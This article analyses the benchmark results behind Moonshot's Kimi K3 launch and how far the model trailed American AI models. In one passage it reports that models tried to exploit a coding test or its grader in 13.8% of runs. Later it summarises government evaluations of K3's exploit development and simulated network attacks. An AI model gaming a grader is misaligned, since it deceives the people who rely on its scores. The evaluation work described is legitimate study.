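Moonshot evidently reused older scores for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on MLS-Bench-Lite and MCPMark, since they are identical to those in the June announcement. Opus 4.8 gained between two and eight points on the three tests where Moonshot had newer figures. A new run on MCPMark might therefore have narrowed K3's 18.1-point lead there, but probably wouldn't have closed it.

On FrontierSWE, Moonshot's table reverses the order of two older models. The Decoder had reported GLM-5.2 at 74.4, one point behind Opus 4.8, but Moonshot's table puts GLM-5.2 slightly ahead, at 67.3 to 66.7. Moonshot recalculated the scores with the benchmark's official program. The reversal needn't be a mistake, because adding strong new models to a dominance ranking can lower one older model's score more than another's. The order of two close models on this test therefore means little, but K3's 14.5-point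 lead over Opus 4.8 is far larger than the change in the gap between Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2.

Moonshot ran K3 itself on BrowseComp but took the Claude and GPT models' scores from Anthropic and OpenAI. It condensed K3's search history using a method from Anthropic's model cards, so K3 and the Claude models were tested in fairly similar ways. Without that method, K3 scores the same as Sol instead of ranking first.

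### Slower chips and recalibrated tasks

Moonshot ran SWE-Marathon and PostTrainBench on H20s, chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. An H20 does far fewer calculations per second than the H100 that PostTrainBench officially uses.

Some SWE-Marathon tasks require a program to reach a certain speed on a graphics chip, and a good program could miss the target on an H20 just because the chip is slow. Moonshot therefore recalibrated the speed targets, reference solutions and software environment for those tasks, but did not change the checks for correctness and cheating. The cheating checks matter because Desai and colleagues found that models tried to exploit the test or its grader in 13.8% of runs.

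This seems fair to the models Moonshot ran itself (K3, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Sol), since they all faced the same altered tasks. But Moonshot used a version of the benchmark from 9 July, before version 1.1 was finished, so its scores aren't comparable with official ones.

GPT-5.5's score of 14.0 is the least well supported number in the coding results. Moonshot named a harness for the four models it ran and a source for GLM-5.2's score, but gave neither for GPT-5.5. The score also differs from the 12.0 that The Executive Brief reported for GPT-5.5 when GLM-5.2 came out.

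GPT-5.5's score probably comes from an older version of the tasks. The four models that Moonshot ran scored between 35 and 42, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 scored 14 and 13. GLM-5.2's 13.0 is from Z.ai's launch post, but SemiAnalysis reports that the model scored 19.4 on version 1.1. Mercor (2026) also ran a related test with twelve tasks based on products such as Google Docs and Shopify. GPT-5.5 passed 73% there, close to Sol's 74% and ahead of Opus 4.8's 65%. If the conditions were equal, GPT-5.5 would be unlikely to match Sol on one test and score barely a third as much on the other.

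If GPT-5.5's score rose by the same proportion on the newer tasks as GLM-5.2's did, it would be about 21, half of K3's 42. K3 would still score higher, but its 28-point lead isn't a reliable measure of the difference.

PostTrainBench is harder to judge. Moonshot ran K3, Fable 5 and Sol three times each on H20s but took the scores for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 from the official results. Fable 5 scored 10.7 points higher in Moonshot's runs than in the earlier published result. If Moonshot's setup raised K3's score by the same amount, its comparable score would be about 26, below both Opus 4.8 (34.1) and GPT-5.5 (28.4).

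That reading is pessimistic, because slower chips ought to make the task harder and Fable 5's earlier score may have suffered from refusals. In Moonshot's runs, Opus 4.8 automatically took over any request that Fable 5 refused. Even so, K3's 2.5-point lead over Opus 4.8 on this test shows very little until someone runs both models under the same conditions.

### Refusals and fallbacks

Fable 5 fell back on another model in 7 of the 20 SWE-Marathon tasks, and Moonshot AI acknowledged that this may have lowered Fable 5's score. It scored 35.0, behind K3 and even Opus 4.8.

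The fallbacks make it impossible to tell how well Fable 5 did on this test. If the seven tasks that fell back to Opus 4.8 earned no credit, Fable 5 earned the equivalent of seven passes on the other 13, a rate of 54%. If Opus 4.8 passed those seven at its usual rate of 40%, Fable 5's rate on the other 13 was only about 32%. K3 scored 42.0, between the two.

Moonshot gave fuller counts for Kimi Code Bench 2.0, which has 80 tasks, some of them about cybersecurity. Fable 5 had 13 fallbacks and one refusal, Sol had ten refusals and GPT-5.5 had three. (A later version of the launch post, also from Moonshot AI, puts Sol's share at 10%, although ten out of 80 is 12.5%.)

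K3 beat Sol by 72.9 to 64.8 on this test. If Sol scored zero on the 10 tasks it refused, it averaged 74.1 on the other 70, slightly above K3's average on all 80. The same adjustment raises GPT-5.5's average from 69.0 to 71.7, still below K3's. Refusals could explain all of K3's lead over Sol here, but a proper comparison would also need K3's average on only the tasks each rival attempted, which Moonshot didn't publish.

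Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on what the score is for. A programmer who pays for a model gets no answer when it refuses, even if it could have done the work, so leaving out refusals would make Sol look more useful to that programmer than it is. Refusals also depend on the task, and a programmer who never does security work would see fewer.

A measure of capability should exclude refusals, because when a safety filter blocks a request, the result doesn't show whether the model could have written the code. This matters in comparisons between countries or laboratories, which are usually meant to show what each can build. When NIST, the US government's standards institute, compared the cyber abilities of K3 and American closed models, it tested the American models with their system-level safeguards disabled. Moonshot, as an ordinary customer, could not do this. If a request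 really is dangerous, refusing it is the right result, and a test that scores the refusal as zero rewards models with weaker safeguards.

K3's win over Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam has the same weakness. Fable 5 ran at xhigh effort instead of max, and the leaderboard marks 40% of its tasks as downgraded. These problems don't explain much of Opus 4.8's lower scores, since Moonshot reported no refusals or fallbacks for that model.

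### How much could be noise?

One task on Kimi Code Bench is worth 1.25 points, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 by 1.2. If each task is simply passed or failed, the standard error (the typical size of the error from having only a limited number of tasks) is

√(0.729 × 0.271 / 80) ≈ 0.05, or about 5 points.

The two models did the same tasks, so the standard error of the difference between their scores depends on how often one passed a task that the other failed. If that happened on 16 of the 80 tasks, the standard error would also be 5 points, about four times K3's lead. The test therefore gives almost no information about which model is better.

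The real calculation is probably a little more complicated, because K3's 72.9% works out at 58.3 tasks. A single run scored only by passes and failures would give a whole number, so Moonshot must have averaged several runs or given partial credit. Averaging repeated runs reduces the effect of luck on the score, but it can't correct for an unusual choice of tasks.

SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks, so the same formula gives K3's score a standard error of 11 points, and its two-point lead over Opus 4.8 doesn't by itself show that K3 is better. But noise alone can't explain K3's 43 wins in 45 tests.

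### What Moonshot chose to test

Moonshot wrote three of the tests in its launch table: Kimi Code Bench, PerceptionBench and DECK-Bench. A company can tune a model to its own test, even unintentionally, because it builds both around the same idea of good work. But K3 came second on all three, behind Fable 5 on Kimi Code Bench and behind Sol on the other two.

The choice of public tests probably mattered more. scaling01 pointed out that 24 of the 35 results in the launch table were for agentic work or vision, and that the table had no tests of serious mathematics, long context, cybersecurity, biology or safety.

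The model card fills some of those gaps by adding the long-document test AA-LCR and the physics test CritPt. K3 lost to GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and Sol on CritPt, so Moonshot was evidently willing to publish a poor result. But its longer table still has no tests devoted to advanced mathematics, cybersecurity or safety.

The model card now covers eight of the nine tests in version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index. It leaves out AA-Omniscience, on which K3 had a higher hallucination rate than its predecessor. Moonshot may have had another reason for the omission, but a reader of the model card wouldn't learn about one of K3's clearest weaknesses.

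### What changed after launch day

K3's score rose on four tests between the two tables and stayed the same on the others. Artificial Analysis made one of the changes, raising K3's GDPval-AA rating from 1,668 to 1,686 while the five rivals' ratings fell by 3 to 13 points. The higher APEX-Agents score came from an outside leaderboard, so K3's original score on that test was apparently too low.

The comparisons on Toolathlon and JobBench are more questionable, because Moonshot raised K3's scores after launch day without explaining why. The only rival score that changed on either test was Sol's on JobBench, which fell from 46.5 to 45.4. On Toolathlon, K3 gained 3.3 points, which turned its losses to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 into wins. On JobBench, K3 rose from 52.9 to 54.3 but would have beaten both older models anyway. If Moonshot reran K3 after fixing a fault, it should have said so, and if it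 gave only K3 another attempt, the comparison is unfair. There is a good case for using the launch-day scores on Toolathlon, where Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 beat K3.

One correction cut K3's lead over Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench from 3.7 points to 0.3, a difference of less than a third of a task. Moonshot AI originally listed Fable 5 at 84.6, but the model card gives 88.0. The original number was identical to Opus 4.8's, so it may have been a copying error.

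The notes improved too. On launch day, Moonshot didn't mention the H20 version of SWE-Marathon, Fable 5's fallbacks on it, or the refusals on Kimi Code Bench. People who saw K3 at the top of SWE-Marathon that day had no way of knowing that its strongest rival had fallen back to another model for part of the test. Moonshot later disclosed all of this in the model card and the revised post. However, the revised post is less precise about the Nvidia chips in the kernel-optimisation contest, describing them only as "Hopper GPUs" where the original specified the H200.

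### The ten tests that outsiders scored

The best evidence in Moonshot's table comes from the tests for which it took every model's score, including K3's, from outside sources. Artificial Analysis supplied the scores for GDPval-AA, AA-Briefcase, τ³-Banking, Harvey Lab-AA and SciCode. Vals AI supplied those for CorpFin, Finance Agent and Legal Research Bench, and the scores for APEX-Agents and Agents' Last Exam came from their official leaderboards.

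| K3 against | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 7 |

This is close to the pattern in the full table, so Moonshot's own measurements can't be the main reason for K3's success against the older models. Some of the leads are small, such as 0.4 points over Opus 4.8 on Legal Research Bench, but K3 beat Opus 4.8 by 5.2 points and GPT-5.5 by 2.6 on SciCode, and by 5.8 and 2.1 on τ³-Banking.

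Moonshot still chose which outside results to include. Only three of the ten tests were in the launch table, and Moonshot added the other seven after K3's scores were available, so it could have left out tests that K3 lost. The Intelligence Index is a useful check because Artificial Analysis had fixed its tests and weights before K3's release. K3 also led both models on that index, but by only one or two points. The outside evidence therefore supports Moonshot's ranking of K3 above both models more strongly than it supports a large lead.

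Nine of the ten tests cover office, legal, financial or customer-service work, and only SciCode covers coding. For software engineering, the best check on Moonshot's numbers is K3's score in the DeepSWE leaderboard's own harness. Snorkel AI (2026) provides another check, having run each model three times on difficult software tasks that aren't in Moonshot's table. K3 solved 20.2% of them to Snorkel's stricter standard, compared with 18.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, the version before Opus 4.8, and K3's output cost a third as much. But MiniMax M3, a cheaper open model that Moonshot didn't include among K3's rivals, solved 21.1%.

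None of the ten covers vision. Moonshot's vision results avoid most of the harness problems, since many of the tests just ask questions about an image. Moonshot also averaged three runs on nearly all the vision tests. An independent rerun would be especially useful for the comparison with GPT-5.5, where several of K3's leads were tiny.

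## How did K3 do on tests that Moonshot left out?

K3's results varied much more on these tests than in Moonshot's tables. It trailed the best American models by about 50 points in research mathematics, by 44 in exploit development (turning a known software flaw into a working attack) and by about 30 on a set of visual puzzles. On the puzzles it also finished far behind GPT-5.5, which it had beaten on nearly every test Moonshot chose. But it matched newer American models on a test of defensive security work and on a set of interactive games.

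A test's absence from the launch table isn't suspicious in itself, because Moonshot couldn't have run some tests alone. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI, both covered below, score models on questions their makers don't publish. But Moonshot could have run public cybersecurity benchmarks itself. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, described them as "conspicuously missing" when the model came out.

### Research mathematics

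FrontierMath is a set of 338 original problems that expert mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

The model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a small program that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing one earns nothing. Only the final number is graded, so a model can earn the point through a shortcut or miss it despite a nearly complete argument.

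K3 scored about 39% on Tier 4, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic came close to 90%, as The Decoder reported in July. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the tier has 43 problems, two of them public, and Epoch scores models on the other 41. So K3 solved about 16 problems, and a model at 90% solved about 37. The standard error of K3's score is

√(0.39 × 0.61 / 41) ≈ 0.076, or about 8 points.

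K3's true success rate on problems like these could plausibly be from 24% to 54%, which is far below 90%.

Technical trouble could have lowered K3's score by a few answers, but not by fifty points. Moonshot's servers were overloaded in the days after launch, and Epoch has sometimes marked a problem as wrong when a company's service kept failing. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records three such problems out of 48 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Three problems would change K3's score by 7 points. Epoch also stops a model after a million tokens of combined input and output per problem, which could lower the score of a model that produces long reasoning.

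The benchmark had serious faults until Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June 2026, five weeks before K3's release. An AI-assisted review in May had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the corrected version dealt with errors in 42% of all problems. In Tier 4, Epoch fixed 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. Those errors shouldn't affect K3's score, but scores from before the correction aren't comparable with it.

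Another complication is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems. In the old Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. This access could help OpenAI's models, but it can't explain the high scores of Anthropic's. There was also little sign of a benefit in an earlier test, where GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had never received.

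The Decoder's report doesn't give FrontierMath scores for Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Both came out before the June correction, so any scores from their launches would be for the old set of problems. K3's FrontierMath result is strong evidence that it was well behind the best mathematical models of July, but it doesn't show how K3 compared with these two older models. The closest substitute is CritPt, the physics test in Moonshot's own table, where K3 finished between them.

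### Exploit development and a simulated attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks in the week after its launch. They describe their joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), as preliminary. They ran only a selection of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

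The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 tasks, each based on a real flaw found since 2023 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model starts with the flaw and tries to develop an attack. It earns credit for each milestone, the highest being control over the target.

The second test, called "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

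| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% | 24.4% |
| ExploitBench tasks taken to the highest level | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average progress through the 32-step attack | 17 steps | 28.5 steps | 11 steps |

Bad luck is unlikely to explain why K3 never reached the highest level on any of the 41 tasks. If it had a 7% chance on each task, it would fail on all 41 only about one time in twenty. Its true rate is therefore probably below 7%, while the leading American models reached that level on almost half of the tasks.

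K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The two most reliable American models had done it in six and seven attempts out of ten. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps completed is a better guide to the gap between the models. The single success does show that K3 can sometimes carry out the whole attack unaided. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody defended the network, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had built in a route to the end.

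The comparison measures ability fairly, because the institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards and K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the work. It doesn't show how much each model would help an attacker in practice. The public versions of the American models block much of this work, so the practical gap could be far smaller or could even favour K3.

UK AISI / CAISI also placed K3 on a general scale of cyber ability. They based K3's position on ExploitBench alone but used more tasks from more areas of security for the other models, so they gave K3 a wider margin of error. That margin can't account for everything ExploitBench leaves out. For example, if K3 is weaker at exploit development than at other security work, the estimate of its overall ability is too low.

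The assessment groups the leading American models together, so it doesn't show how K3 compares with Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 individually. UK AISI's earlier work provides a rough lower bound for K3. In a passage that thezvi quotes, the institute reported that GLM-5.2 got as far through the simulated network as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2.

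### Defensive security

K3 did much better at defensive security work. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 50 tasks. In each task, the model reads a report about an intrusion, searches computer logs for traces of it, and writes rules to detect the same activity in future. The score runs from 0 to 1, and half of it depends on whether the model's search finds the right log entries.

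The benchmark normally allows 70 messages per task. Under that limit, K3 scored 0.69 and ranked first of the 26, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.010. The lead was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.042 to 0.055).

A model that hits the limit gets zero for the whole task, including stages it has already completed. Garg and colleagues therefore also tested the models with up to 300 messages:

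| Model | Score with up to 300 messages | Cost of all 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0.74 | $2 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.72 | $32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.71 | $28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.69 | $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.68 | at least $9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.68 | $10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.66 | $13 |

K3 matched the newer Claude Opus 5 on this test, unlike on ExploitBench. But the test hardly separates strong models from one another. Qwen3.8-27B, which has about a hundredth of K3's parameters, scored only 0.04 less. The result is good news for a company that wants to write detection rules with a model it can run itself, but it is much weaker evidence that K3 equals Opus 5 in general. K3 was also expensive, costing 19 times as much as GLM-5.3-flash.

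The paper doesn't cover Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Fable 5.

### Visual puzzles and unfamiliar games

K3's clearest loss to one of the two older models was on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle set run by the ARC Prize foundation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the model has to apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles need almost no specialist knowledge. ARC-AGI-1 is an older, easier set of the same kind.

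The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results* and ARC Prize's page about K3. GPT-5.5's score dates from its release in April.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, best version | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh effort | not given | 85.0% |
| Kimi K3, max effort | 94.5% | 60.4% |
| Kimi K3, high effort | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K3, low effort | 65.7% | 12.4% |

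K3 is about 25 points behind GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2. Even if the test had only 100 puzzles, the standard error of K3's score would be about 5 points, so chance can't explain the gap. Spending can't explain it either, since K3 cost $1.59 per puzzle and GPT-5.5 cost $1.87. Five days after K3's launch, Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of its smaller and cheaper models, which got the same score as K3.

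On ARC-AGI-1, the older and easier set, K3 is only three or four points behind the American leaders. All the strong models score close to the maximum there, so K3 looks closer to the leaders than it does on the harder puzzles.

K3's scores also depend heavily on reasoning effort. On ARC-AGI-2, it scores about five points lower at high effort than at max, but low effort cuts its score by four fifths. People who choose low effort to save money or time are unlikely to get anything like Moonshot's published results on similar problems.

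At the end of July, K3's max scores were the highest that ARC Prize had recorded for an open-weight model on either set. GLM-5.3-Flash broke the ARC-AGI-2 record in August with 65.8%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 72.9% in September. As of 20 November, ARC Prize still listed no score for K3 on ARC-AGI-3, its newest test, which consists of small games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. GPT-5.6 Sol held the record on that test, 7.8%, on the day K3 came out, and Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.2% eight days later.

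K3 did well on another set of interactive puzzle games, a private benchmark called Witness by the researcher Guanghan Ning. K3 statistically tied with Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, which scored 43.4, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 had improved on Opus 4.8 overall, so K3 was probably at least level with Opus 4.8.

This result counts against the simple theory that K3 handles familiar tasks but fails at new ones. Moonshot couldn't have trained K3 on Witness, and a score of 43.4 leaves a better model room to score much higher. K3's poor score on ARC-AGI-2 may have a narrower cause, such as less training on grid puzzles than its American rivals, but the published scores can't confirm that.

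### Debate, biology and tax

Other outside testers published quick results in the first days after launch. These results are useful mainly because they cover subjects that the larger tests don't.

K3 came second on Lech Mazur's Debate Benchmark, behind Fable 5. In this test, two models debate a topic over several rounds, then swap sides and debate it again, because one position is often easier to defend. Three other models decide who won. K3 also came third on Mazur's extended version of Connections, a New York Times word puzzle, with a score of 95.8, though it cost more to run than Fable 5.

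On GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI's test of judgement in long computational biology problems, K3 beat both GPT-5.5 and Opus. thezvi wrote that no earlier open model had come close. Fable 5 refused most of the questions, so its result doesn't measure the frontier.

K3 passed none of its attempts on *DAYJOB*, Surge AI's benchmark for AI tax agents, which requires a score of at least 95% on the grading criteria to pass. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%. Both came out in September, and the top-ranked models are all newer than K3, so the result shows how far K3 had fallen behind by autumn more than how it compared in July. Two newer models, Mistral Large 4 and Qwen 3.8 Max, also scored zero. Because the pass mark is so strict, a model could score zero whether its work was nearly good enough or useless.

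Strict marking doesn't always count against K3. According to thezvi, K3 met every criterion on a larger share of tasks in Artificial Analysis' legal test than any other model, by a wide margin. He wanted someone to check that result before relying on it.

A well-known measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, does not cover K3. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes half the time. The latest update listed in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is from 8 May 2026, before K3's launch, and the page names GPT-5.5 among recent models without an estimate. METR says an estimate usually takes at least one or two weeks of work. For an open model, it must also find a host that keeps no record of its private tasks.

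### K3 against the two older models

Few of these tests compare K3 directly with GPT-5.5, and even fewer compare it with Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 easily beat K3 on ARC-AGI-2 but lost to it on GeneBench-Pro. On DeepSec, a private security benchmark, the software developer Malte Ubl found K3 similar to GPT-5.5 and a tier below GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a better result than ExploitBench might suggest. However, another tester, who goes by s1r1us, found K3 worse than xAI's Grok 4.5 on most of his own security tests, which he said included V8 exploits, the same area as ExploitBench. He also said he needed to do more testing.

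Only two of these results bear on Opus 4.8, and both favour K3: the biology test, if the Opus in that comparison was 4.8, and the indirect result from Witness. That is far less evidence than Moonshot's table offers, but it gives no reason to think that Opus 4.8 would beat K3 on other tests.

In Moonshot's table, K3 led GPT-5.5 only narrowly in reasoning and vision. On abstract visual puzzles, K3 lost to GPT-5.5 by 25 points, a larger gap than all but one of its leads over GPT-5.5 in the table. A buyer who needed abstract visual reasoning had good grounds to prefer GPT-5.5 in July, regardless of how many tests K3 won in Moonshot's table.

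## Did the results show that China had caught up with the American frontier?

K3 had caught up with the American frontier in some kinds of work, such as building web pages, but not in general ability. It was five to seven weeks behind the best public American models on the Intelligence Index and about five months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives more weight to mathematics and knowledge.

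### Who made the claim, and who doubted it

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* began by saying that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". Its next sentence said only that K3 had caught up with "models that defined the U.S. frontier just weeks ago". That fairly describes Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but it doesn't support the headline. Axios based the bigger claim on two Arena results, K3's first place in front-end coding and its rank above Opus 4.8 for text. It also mentioned that OpenAI and Anthropic were building newer systems that could restore some of the lead.

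Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute think tank in Washington, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes him as writing that a gap of six to eight months with the US had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, put the gap at "zero months, zero weeks" in its essay *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet*.

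Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told reporters that K3 might be "the single biggest release of the year". According to Fortune (2026), he also thought it marked the moment open Chinese models were surpassing closed American ones. That was true on Arena's board for web pages, but not on its board for text, where Fable 5 was still ahead.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Axios was wrong and that the Arena results alone were not enough to conclude that the American lead had gone. He estimated that K3 was at least four months behind, and probably six. To set a lower limit on the gap, he pointed out that K3 was clearly weaker than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April, more than three months before K3's launch.

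Others who were impressed by K3 still put it months behind. Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, called K3 "a true frontier model" and estimated that the gap, previously six to nine months, had shrunk to perhaps three to five. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, found K3 about as good at agentic coding as the best public models from the first three months of 2026.

### Two kinds of gap

scaling01 distinguishes two questions that people often mix up. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the frontier stood where K3 stood at launch. The forward-looking gap is how long K3's makers will need to reach today's frontier.

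We can estimate from existing scores how long ago American models performed as well as Kimi K3, but we can only forecast how long Moonshot will take to reach the level American models had achieved by K3's launch. The two periods will be equal only if Moonshot improves as fast as the American companies did. If it improves more slowly, it will need more than five months to make the progress they made in five.

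K3's score rarely matches an American model's exactly, so scaling01 finds the American models that scored just below and just above it and counts how long before K3 each came out. On the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 4.8 scored just below K3 and came out 49 days earlier, while Claude Fable 5 scored just above it and came out 37 days earlier. This puts the gap at 1.2 to 1.6 months.

That estimate depends heavily on one or two points. If K3 had scored 55 instead of 57, level with GPT-5.5, the gap would have been 84 days, or 2.8 months. scaling01 also fitted smooth curves through the American and Chinese scores. This method is less sensitive to a single result and gave a gap of 2.9 months.

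### How the ECI works

Epoch AI's ECI combines many benchmarks without anyone choosing a weight for each. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and the difficulty of the questions at the same time.

The ECI gives each model one number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope s. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

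When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. With a slope of 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one 20 points above should score 88%. The curve has the same shape as the one Arena uses for votes, with the benchmark in place of the opposing model.

Software then estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the recorded scores. Models don't all need to have taken the same tests, because a good score on a hard test and a very good score on an easy one can indicate the same capability. An easy test provides little information about the strongest models, since they all score near the top of its curve.

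K3's ECI score is a single number, so it doesn't show how uneven the model's abilities were. K3 was excellent at making web pages and poor at research mathematics, and the score falls somewhere in between.

### Weeks on one index, months on the other

The day after K3's launch, scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for it, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. That put K3 between GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier.

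Epoch AI has since published its own score for K3, which was 157.3 in its data of 1 September, with a 90% interval of 154.7 to 159.7. K3 didn't gain on the American models, because Epoch's scores for other models had risen too. Fable 5, for example, went from 160 to 162.5. K3 still scores between the same two OpenAI models, so the estimated lag is still 4.4 to 5.3 months. Its score is about halfway between theirs, which makes the best estimate 4.9 months. K3's margin of error widens the range to roughly four to seven months, if the other models' scores are treated as exact.

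In the same data, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1, GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 and Opus 4.8 scores 157.7. K3 is therefore about level with the two older models, although it beat them on nearly every test in Moonshot's table.

The two indexes disagree mainly because they use different tests. Agentic work and coding, where K3 was strong, made up 58% of the Intelligence Index. scaling01's preliminary ECI score used two groups of FrontierMath problems, a high-school mathematics competition, chess puzzles, factual questions and Humanity's Last Exam, along with only two agentic tests. The Intelligence Index may be more relevant to a company that wants a coding agent, but the ECI is the better measure of which country has the more capable AI, because capability includes research mathematics.

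The size of the gap also depends on which models K3 is compared with. Epoch's frontier includes OpenAI's higher-priced "Pro" versions, which weren't in the July comparison on the Intelligence Index. Without them, K3 falls between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and the gap shrinks to between 2.8 and 4.4 months, which is still longer than Fedasiuk's "matter of weeks".

### The eight-month estimate for DeepSeek

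In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift*. K3's gap, less than three months later, was five months. The difference may overstate how quickly China was catching up, because DeepSeek V4 Pro wasn't the best Chinese model at the time, at least by the ECI.

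The table applies scaling01's method to Epoch's September scores.

| Chinese model | Release | ECI | Months behind the American frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | 5.0 to 6.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 149.2 | 8.5 to 10.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2 to 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
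| Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August 2026 | 156.4 | 4.9 to 5.8 |

By the ECI, DeepSeek V4 Pro was slightly further behind than CAISI estimated. But Moonshot's K2.6, released four days earlier, was only five or six months behind. The gap between the best Chinese model and the American frontier shrank by about one month from April to July.

DeepSeek R1 had also come closer to the American frontier than K3 did. It was probably less than three months behind when it caused similar alarm in January 2025, and American companies then pulled further ahead. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. K3's gap was near the short end of that range. thezvi pointed out that K3's preliminary score was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

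### Training aimed at benchmarks

K3's top places contrast with its weak results in research mathematics, exploit development and abstract puzzles. One possible explanation is that Moonshot trained it for the tests that people watch. thezvi argues that training on the test questions themselves has become less common, and that companies now concentrate on the kinds of task that benchmarks measure. A model trained this way can improve at short, well-defined jobs without improving as much at the messier ones they are meant to represent.

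scaling01's work includes a rough check. They used other models' results to convert K3's score on the Intelligence Index into an ECI score, and got 158.3. The score they calculated directly from K3's benchmarks was 2.8 points lower, a difference equal to between two and three months of progress at the frontier. K3 therefore did better on the Intelligence Index than its results elsewhere would suggest. However, the conversion is imprecise, with an 80% interval of 154.5 to 162.0, so this could be chance.

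thezvi quotes mixed reports from early users. One said K3 delivered only 70% to 90% of what he wanted from each request. Another thought it was the first open Chinese model to deserve its benchmark scores. thezvi expected K3's practical performance to fall modestly short of those scores, partly because it ran every test at maximum effort. That is a weak argument, because most of the rivals in Moonshot's table also ran at maximum effort.

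If Moonshot put most of its effort into coding and office work, that would explain both K3's strengths and its weakness in mathematics. This is a much more plausible explanation for its best results than memorised answers, since K3 also did well on AA-Briefcase's private tasks. Training of that kind produces real ability, but in a narrower area than "caught up in frontier AI" implies.

### Learning from American models

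Distillation means training one model on the output of another, usually stronger, model. American companies distill their own models to make smaller versions. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models, which the American companies' terms of service forbid. In a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), its analyst McGuire described the method as querying a model hundreds of thousands or millions of times to generate training data.

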